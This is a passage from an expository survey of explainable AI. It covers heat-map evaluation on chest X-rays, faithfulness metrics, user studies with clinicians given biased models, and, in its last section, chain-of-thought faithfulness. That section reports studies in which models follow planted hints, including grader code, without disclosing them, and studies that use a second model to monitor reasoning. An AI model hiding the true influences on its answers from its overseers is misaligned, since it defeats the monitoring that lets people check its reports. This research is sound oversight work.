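In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps from seven methods with the location of disease on chest X-rays, covering ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined the same findings to show how well humans agree. One measure was the overlap between two outlines, calculated as for the runway detector's rectangles. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located disease significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and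 the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, as expected with a grid of only 49 cells. Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

In 2021 Arun and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Every method failed at least one of their checks, which included randomising the network's weights and comparing the maps of two networks trained in the same way. Networks trained to locate the disease did better than any of the heat maps. A hospital that mainly wants to show doctors where the finding is should therefore probably use such a network.

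A faithful explanation can look wrong to an expert, as with the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. If a chest X-ray classifier relied on the metal marker, a faithful heat map would highlight the marker instead of the disease. Comparing the map with the known location of the disease therefore tests the classifier and the map together.

Researchers can plant a shortcut so that they know what the network uses. Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing the shortcut when users did not already know what to look for, especially if it was invisible, such as a slight blur. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the network did not use. DeGrave and colleagues want explanations to be required before hospitals use such models, but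 their study supports a narrower rule of using heat maps to raise suspicions and then testing each one by changing the image. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) and found that explanations had clearer effects on doctors' opinions of the system than on their decisions.

### Why the tests disagree

Different tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even when nobody has made a mistake. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a model that scores 20 when all four of its inputs are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12 for the first input, 3 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth.

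Three explanations give the inputs different values. The first test, called infidelity, measures the average squared difference between these values and the falls of 12, 3, 2 and 1. The other two tests use only the two highest-ranked inputs in each explanation.

| Values given to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost if only the top two stay (lower is better) | Score lost if the top two go (higher is better) |
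|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each test. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but its top two inputs are almost useless by themselves because the first input only has a large effect in combination with the third or fourth. Many networks combine evidence in this way, so there is no reason to expect the tests to agree better on X-rays.

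Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight common tests in a shared form and found that they differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, which model responses they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. In their view, the tests differ in what they measure, not just in how well they measure it. A highlighted region can mean that the output depends on this region, or that this region would be enough for the output. Both are claims about the model's behaviour, and one can be true while the other is false, so people need to decide which claim they are testing before they can check whether an explanation is accurate.

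They advise choosing a test that fits how the explanation will be used, and publishing the choices with the reasons for them. Those reasons can come from the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. For the X-ray classifier, a developer who suspects that it relies on the metal marker should remove the marker and measure the change. A developer who wants to know whether the lungs contain enough evidence should cover everything else.

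Context does not settle every choice. Shanklin and colleagues' own example is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, which uses a form of Shapley values to select the reasons given on US credit refusal notices. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the notice counts against this ranking but does not provide a rule to replace it.

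Their account covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, which excludes remove and retrain and, by the same logic, randomising the weights. They also accept that some disagreement comes from measurement problems, such as the strange images that deletion produces. A developer could still pick the test on which its product does best and justify that choice afterwards. Publishing the choices at least lets an auditor see this and try another test.

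### Concepts, prototypes and parts

A heat map shows which part of the image influenced the classifier, but not what the classifier responded to there. If the lower left lung is red, it may have been fluid, a scar or a cable on the patient's chest. Concept-based explanations try to show which. For TCAV, a method Kim and colleagues published in 2018, the user collects images that show a concept, such as fluid, and random images that do not. A simple linear classifier finds the direction $v$ in the network's internal values that separates the two groups. TCAV then measures the share of images of a disease for which a small step along $v$ would raise the disease's score. Because the user has to choose the concept first, TCAV cannot reveal that the classifier relies on a metal marker that nobody suspects.

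A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the classifier by first estimating a list of named findings and then calculating the diagnosis from this list alone. Koh and colleagues tried this in 2020 on knee X-rays and other images. A doctor can correct a wrong finding and see how the diagnosis changes. However, the estimates can also carry information unrelated to the findings. For example, values of 0.62 for one finding and 0.64 for another may encode something else about the image that the last step uses.

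Prototype models compare regions of an image with typical examples from training. ProtoPNet, from Chen and colleagues in 2019, might classify a bird by matching its head and wing to a head and a wing from training pictures, and show those matches as the explanation. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities, so the explanation seems to be the calculation itself.

This holds only if the number for the head comes from the head. Many newer models use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and mixes information between all of them at each layer. After a few layers, the values for the head's patches also contain information about the wing and the background. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams call this leakage and measure it in two ways in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026).

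Their isolation test gives the network the patches of one region at a time, with no other patch present, and combines the results as usual. If accuracy falls, the classifier may have needed information that its explanation credited to the wrong place. As a trained network has never seen isolated regions before, they also retrained its last layers under isolation. The other measure works on pixels. If $e_n(x)$ is the evidence that a model reports for region $n$, and $x_n$ is the image with all other regions blanked out, then

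$$\text{cross-part conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_n) - e_n(x)|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}.$$

It is zero if the evidence for each region comes only from that region.

They tested five part-based and prototype-based classifiers, including one by Zhu and colleagues, and SOP, a model that already processes groups of patches separately. Their own model, IsoPartFormer, processes six parts of the object in isolation. It adds a separate term for each of the 15 pairs of parts, so the classifier can still use combinations of parts. The score for a class is exactly the sum of these terms. The table shows results for photographs of 200 bird species. The last column gives the rank correlation between the importance a model assigns to each part and the effect of removing that part from the picture, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated.

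| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 0.23 |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% (not isolated) | – | 91.9% | 0.94 |

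The third column overstates the leakage for some models. PDiscoFormer lost 33 percentage points under isolation but regained 29 after retraining, so most of its loss came from unfamiliar input rather than a need for the other regions. The pixel measurements are stronger evidence of leakage. In the five part-based and prototype-based models, 62% to 108% of the evidence credited to a part remained after Tomczyk and colleagues blanked out that part. A user who reads that the beak determined the classification would often see nearly the same score for a bird with no visible beak.

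The correlation of 0.94 is a large improvement on the others, which reached at most 0.34, but the design partly guarantees it. Each term depends only on its own part or pair, so removing a part can't change the terms that don't include it. Separate processing is not enough on its own, since SOP leaked little and still had a correlation of only 0.04. The loss of accuracy was small, at 0.7 points on birds and up to about 3 on aircraft and cars. IsoPartFormer's main version also uses a much larger network than its competitors, although a version of similar size still reached 90.7% on birds.

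Nobody has yet shown that this method works for chest X-rays. It needs parts that look alike from one image to the next, such as beaks and wings, while pneumonia can spread over both lungs without a clear border. It also shows which part affected the decision but not what the classifier detected there, so a cable across the left lung would still appear as evidence from the left lung. A developer could test for this by removing the cable from the image and running the classifier again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers.

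## What people learn from explanations: an experiment with 200 participants

A computer can test a heat map by removing parts of the X-ray, which measures how well the map matches the model. Researchers usually assume that a closer match also helps the person reading the map, but few have checked. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by giving 200 people explanations whose faithfulness ("correctness" in the paper) was known exactly.

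### Predicting a simulated AI

The participants' task was forward simulation, or predicting a model's output from the input and the explanation. This tests understanding only if people can't guess the answer another way, which they often can with photographs. Baer and colleagues describe an earlier image classification study in which participants often succeeded even though the heat maps highlighted the wrong area, probably because they recognised the pictures themselves.

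To prevent this, Baer and colleagues used curves with no meaning. Each curve had 200 points and varied at random, and the researchers added a peak or valley 30 points long somewhere along it. A simulated AI answered A for a peak and B for a valley, so the researchers knew the true reason for every answer. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, which made the added one hard to find without help.

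The explanation was a coloured band over the curve, drawn to look like a typical heat map. At 100% correctness, it covered the 30 relevant points. At 70%, it was shifted slightly, so it covered 21 of them and nine irrelevant points next to them. Even a fully correct band only showed participants where to look, and they still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

Each participant saw explanations at one of four accuracy levels: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, then made 20 test predictions without feedback. Half of the answers were A, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

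### Close to guessing at 70%

| Correctness of the explanations | Participants | Average accuracy of test predictions | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20 predictions, would matter. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. At 85%, average accuracy was 6.6 points lower than at 100%, but this result is inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further fall of 10 points.

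They see this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation do no more harm. The lack of a further fall is weak evidence for this, though, because participants at 70% were already within 4.4 points of guessing. Their average couldn't have fallen another 10 points without dropping below chance. The more useful result is probably that moving the band by nine points out of 30 removed most of its benefit.

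The averages also hide a split between participants. With perfect explanations, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, but many others stayed near chance, even though the rule fits into one short sentence. With the 70% and 55% explanations, nobody got more than 75% right. Poorer explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

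### Good predictions and the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect explanations, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the band without being able to put the rule into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Across all four groups, another 23 people described only the coloured areas. They may not have realised they had to look at the curve underneath.

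People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although that group did little better than guessing. Participants' ratings of the explanations were weakly to moderately related to their own accuracy when the explanations were perfect, and mostly unrelated otherwise. A developer who only asks users whether an explanation was helpful could therefore miss that it taught them nothing.

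The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a misplaced band is worse than no band. Explanations had the same quality in practice and in the test, so poor ones may have kept people from learning the rule or from applying it. Researchers could separate these effects by giving people perfect bands in practice and misplaced ones in the test. The percentages also can't be converted into deletion-test scores, because real methods make more varied errors than a shift to one side.

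The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so any explanation that described the AI correctly described the task correctly too. Participants therefore never had to notice errors by the AI, which a doctor using a diagnostic model has to do.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help with this. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

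Each clinician also got six cases with a model's predictions, three from a normal model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. With the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in old patients. The accuracies below come from adding the published changes to the 73.0%.

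| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The normal model helped a little and the biased one did a lot of harm. By these averages, if clinicians saw only predictions, the harm would cancel the benefit once about one case in five had a biased prediction. Heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the 11.3 points lost.

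Even here, where the heat maps pointed to the shortcut, a doctor who sees colour over a bone still has to infer that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. Few people would work that out from a patch of colour. The experiment used written cases in an online survey. With a real patient at risk, clinicians might look harder, but they might also have less time.

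### Heat maps added to a prediction

A team that included Guo and Hamarneh asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons first judged the scans alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a heat map explaining the prediction as well. The team had chosen the heat-map method from 16 candidates for its faithfulness to the model, which was 88.0% accurate. Ud Din and colleagues report in their review that the surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of it were wrong.

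The surgeons thus ended up about as accurate as the model alone. If the heat maps had let them spot its errors, their accuracy should have been clearly higher than the model's.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a similar result for radiologists who classified breast lesions. Their accuracy was 75.0% without AI, 75.3% with only a heat map, and 77.8% when they also saw the model's prediction and how certain it was. Of the changes they made because of the heat map alone, 55% were wrong.

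Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the predictions rather than the heat maps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers also did significantly better after seeing the AI's diagnosis than they did unaided, provided the diagnosis was correct. However, that model showed 99.3% confidence in one of its wrong diagnoses, so displaying a model's certainty can mislead readers as well as help them. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 emergency department physicians who received predictions with heat maps during routine work did not change their diagnoses.

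### Insulin doses with shuffled reasons

Explanations can also be lists of reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested such lists with eight clinicians, who recommended insulin doses in 40 cases. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the dose an AI system recommended, and then saw that dose with the main reasons for it, such as recent blood sugar readings. The dose error is the average difference between the recommended dose and the dose that three specialists agreed on.

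| | Alone | With AI dose | With AI dose and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was significant, but the part due to adding the reasons was not. Junior clinicians improved the most. Senior clinicians barely became more accurate, but their confidence also rose.

In ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's dose the same but secretly made its reasons faulty by attaching factors to the wrong effects. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians, so the clinicians were paying attention to the reasons. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the loss could be lower confidence, which would be a sensible response to faulty reasons. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the result is only suggestive.

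The correct explanations came from a relative of SHAP that He and colleagues adjusted until specialists found its reasons medically sensible. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a smaller insulin dose. This combination counted as a reason for less insulin in the original explanation, which is medically wrong, and as a reason for more in the adjusted one, although the insulin model itself had not changed. If the model had used the combination wrongly, the adjusted explanation would hide the fault. Such explanations may teach junior doctors good practice, but they are less suitable for finding the model's mistakes.

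### The average over many experiments

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to the performance of people working with AI. Because this result is an average, some explanations could still help and others harm. The meta-analysis also found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

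Ud Din and colleagues could not average the results of the 51 medical imaging studies they reviewed because the designs differed too much. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that explanations did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Most of the 51 studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians.

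More trust is harmful if it extends to wrong answers. In one of the six studies, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

### When checking is worth the effort

Following a system's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance. It can result from a fairly reasonable calculation. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In simplified form, checking pays if

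$$q \cdot s > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $s$ is the loss from following wrong advice, and $c$ is the cost of a check that would reveal the error.

Suppose a program identifies which exit of a maze can be reached, but it is wrong one time in five, and a wrong answer wastes ten minutes. Checking the answer would save two minutes on average, but solving the maze yourself takes five, so it is better to trust the program. If the program draws its route, you can trace it in 30 seconds, and checking becomes worthwhile. In experiments with mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

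A heat map rarely makes an answer easy to check, because the doctor still has to read the X-ray. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance, with or without added numbers. A medical chatbot makes checking easier when it shows the guideline sentence from which it took a dose, because the user only has to read that sentence.

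An explanation of this kind doesn't have to be faithful, because the drawn route proves that the exit can be reached, whether or not the program reached its answer that way. But many predictions can't be confirmed by anything on the screen, such as that a patient will develop sepsis or that an applicant will repay a loan.

When users can't quickly check a system's answer, the system can still prompt them to compare alternatives. In one experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. In another, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Prompting comparison is a more promising idea than adding another coloured overlay, but both experiments are too small to settle whether it works.

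### Warnings about AI error

A warning that a system makes mistakes is simpler than an explanation of its decisions. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. An AI system gave the right answer for 50 of 60 pictures but was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. One group read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The students then classified more pictures without the AI.

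| Errors on the 40/60 pictures | With the AI | Afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told that 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Told that 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Told nothing | 29% | 19% |

The uninformed group's error rate with the AI was only 5% on the pictures with 60% dark cells, which were equally difficult but which the AI got right. Most of the group's 29% error rate on the pictures the AI got wrong therefore probably came from following its advice. Some students also seem to have kept the AI's bias after the AI was switched off.

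This experiment only partly supports Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The group told about errors did significantly better than the uninformed group in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The difference between the two wordings was not significant, and neither were the differences between groups after the AI was removed.

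The uninformed students later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. They apparently knew roughly how often it was wrong and still followed it more than the others did. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply weigh the risk against the effort. The warning may instead have led students to look more carefully at each picture from the start.

In a second experiment, a general warning about possible AI errors and biases also reduced the bias that people picked up. In a third experiment, which added a group without AI, people who had been warned still made more errors than those who worked alone. The task was easy enough for people to do unaided, so the AI could introduce errors but offer little help. On a task where people need help, warned users might still do better with the AI than without it.

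### A flag instead of a recommendation

The wording of the advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Participants had to send medical help, or the police if they thought the man in crisis might turn violent. Without AI, their decisions showed no significant racial or religious bias.

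Some participants got advice from a language model that the researchers had biased against Black and Muslim men. When the model recommended an action ("you should call for police help"), the odds that clinicians called the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men. The odds were also about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. The recommendations influenced people without clinical training in the same way. When the model only flagged a risk of violence in a call, neither the clinicians nor the people without clinical training showed a significant bias.

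A flag leaves the decision to the person, which may prompt them to think about the case, but it also weakens good advice. With an unbiased model, a recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.7, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.6. A hospital would have to know how often its model is wrong to judge which wording is safer.

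## A reasoning model that writes out its reasons

Clinicians had to guess what a coloured patch on a heat map meant, but a language model can give its reasons in sentences. Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before answering. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was 38% among 42 papers on medical AI and 63% among 27 on autonomous systems.

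There is some reason to trust this text more than a heat map, because a language model computes each token from all the tokens before it, so the written steps can influence the answer. But for every token, the network also does a lot of computation that never appears in the text, and training rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the text describes that computation. Moshkovitz and colleagues list chain of thought among the post hoc explanations, although the model writes it before the answer. That label fits if the answer is already determined when the model starts writing.

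### The hint test

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers plant one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is D.
3. Keep the case only if the model now answers D. Nothing else has changed, so the hint probably caused the switch.
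4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions relying on the hint.

If 30 of 100 answers switch to D and 12 of those 30 texts mention the professor, the rate is 40%. Some models would occasionally switch to D by chance, and in those cases a text that doesn't mention the hint is not misleading. A careful test therefore also measures how often the model picks D without a hint.

The idea goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023, before there were reasoning models. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how they built sets of similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. This could be an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the right answers in the worked examples. The biasing feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it.

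Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint:

- the opinion of a user or expert
- an earlier answer that the model was supposed to have given
- a visual pattern that marked an answer
- metadata containing the answer
- the code of a grading program, from which the answer could be read off
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

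*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. In a further experiment, training that rewarded only the final answer led models to use such hints more often, but the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

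Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. The rate depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. Models were least likely to mention the supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and the expert's opinion (53.9%).

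These rates depend heavily on who or what checks the reasoning. Three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so Young's results don't show that models have become more open since Anthropic's study. The kind of hint matters even more. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Shortcuts that usually lead to the right answer may therefore be the hardest to detect from a model's written reasoning.

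*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions each. It measured how often a model followed a simple hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often the model chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for two open models and 38 for GPT-5.5. These are shares of all the questions, not just of the answers that switched, so they can't be compared directly with Young's. They still show that the problem persists in recent models.

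### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. A network's computation is spread over many values at once, so any account of it in sentences must leave something out. They found that many of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models. When they allowed more computation for answering, models mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

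They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by changing the steps the model writes, which then lead to D. In that case the steps did contribute to the answer, although the text omits the reason the model took them.

This is a good objection to calling every such text a fabrication. Their suggestion that tight length limits explain much of the problem is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's result, because the texts that omitted the hint were the longer ones. The objection also doesn't help a reader much. Suppose a medical model recommends a drug and lists three clinical reasons, but would have recommended another drug if the doctor's note had not named this one. Even if all three reasons are true, the doctor would still want to know that the model had followed the note.

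### Stopping the text early

The second kind of test changes the chain of thought itself and measures the effect on the answer. In the simplest version, the researcher stops the model partway through its reasoning, or before it starts, and asks for the answer immediately. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores each case 0 if the early answer matches the normal one and 1 if it differs. An average of 0.40 means writing the reasoning changed the answer in 40% of cases.

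Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to the research summary in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), stopping the reasoning early often doesn't change the answer, especially with larger models. On easy problems, probes of a model's internal values find the answer well before the text ends. In one study, reasoning models' first written solutions to trivial arithmetic problems were right more than 92% of the time, yet further solutions made up about 40% of the text.

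An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the text is wrong. Somebody who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write a correct derivation, and so can a model. A changed answer proves little about the quality of the reasoning either, because a chain of thought full of logical errors gets the full score if it changes the answer. The test measures whether the answer depended on the text, not whether the text describes what happened in the network.

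### Altering a step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors instead. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. An alteration could be a changed number or a confident statement that a wrong answer was right. If the model continued from the error to a wrong answer, the written step had probably influenced that answer. The table shows the results for Gemma 2, an older model with 9 billion parameters.

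| Questions | Normal accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answer depended on the text. But Jia and Mu had changed numbers only in the mathematics problems, so the type of error could also have explained the difference. They therefore tested the missing combinations. False statements in the school mathematics led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, while changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard did so in 64.5%. Difficulty mattered much more than the type of error.

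Some of the wrong answers may have had other causes, since a model that gets 42% of difficult questions wrong can also fail on a second attempt by chance. But words from the planted error reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the error was usually the cause.

A low percentage is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have used the text carefully enough to find and correct the error, in which case the text was important. When Jia and Mu asked a language model to tell these cases apart, it classified between 4% and 89% of the continuations as ignoring the error, depending on how they worded the instructions. This ambiguity matters most for reasoning models, because they learn in training to check their work. A small reasoning model in the same study followed far fewer planted errors, but that alone doesn't show that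 its text had no effect on its answers.

The two tests can give conflicting results about whether the same model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that removing the last part of the reasoning had less effect than inserting a wrong final value there, which models often copied into their answers.

### Tasks too hard to solve silently

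A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so the text is part of the computation.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, built an experiment on this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The hints in Anthropic's tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything, and the multiple-choice format let it guess the right answer. METR replaced the questions with mathematics problems that the models could not solve without a hint and whose answers were whole numbers, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the hint. It also wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One is an email exchange about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of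 pasta and has 8 inches left. According to the emails, adding 4 to the original length gives the target answer, so a model has to work out that 3 + 8 = 11 and 11 + 4 = 15.

METR counted a hint as requiring written steps if the model gave the correct solution a probability of 1% or less when it had to answer without any reasoning. Among 21,272 runs with such hints, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint.

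The result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness, under which a text passes if it contains the calculation, even if it attributes the numbers to a dream. Under the strict definition, which requires the text to mention the hint, models remained unreliable even on complex hints. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the three models it tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B) follow the hints, because otherwise they often ignored them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that difficult steps appear in the text, but leaves open whether the text accurately describes where those steps came from.

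For many purposes, the written reasoning is enough. METR gave a second model the problem and the first model's reasoning, without the hint, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem itself. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. Even when the hints were simple enough to use without writing out any reasoning about them, it caught 99% on average. But if only one run in 1,000 used a hint, about one flag in 40 would be correct.

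Dhoot's study suggests the pattern holds for newer models. One of his difficult hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, which is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. Even the worst model followed such hints without explanation only 5 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer by chance. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to solve the hints silently or may have been less inclined to follow them, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

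Which tasks need written steps also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed them to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As networks become more capable, METR's reassuring result will probably apply to fewer tasks. So far, models have often written out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. Dhoot found no combination of model and task in which more than 30% of the followed hints went unmentioned. But when a task doesn't require written reasoning, the next change in training could make models stop writing it out.

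A user also can't take a correct answer as a sign that the model's stated reasons are the ones that produced it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a chain of thought and the correctness of the answer. It did find that when the model was more uncertain about its final answer, that answer was less faithful to the reasoning.

### What the user gets to read

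Most of these studies examined the full chain of thought, but users often see only the answer and a short explanation. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the chain of thought with the text users see in 10,506 cases where the same 12 open models had followed a misleading hint. A program searched both texts for words related to the hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
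|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the answer's explanation left out an influence that seems to have been present in the reasoning. The models differed widely. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained such a word, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in only 19.6% of cases.

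Keyword search is a crude measure. It counted "sequence" as a reference to a visual pattern, although in a biology question the word could refer to DNA. Such chance matches are more likely in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer, so the 55.4% may be too high. A text can also mention the professor without saying that the answer depends on the professor's opinion. But the opposite pattern was rare, at 0.5%, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

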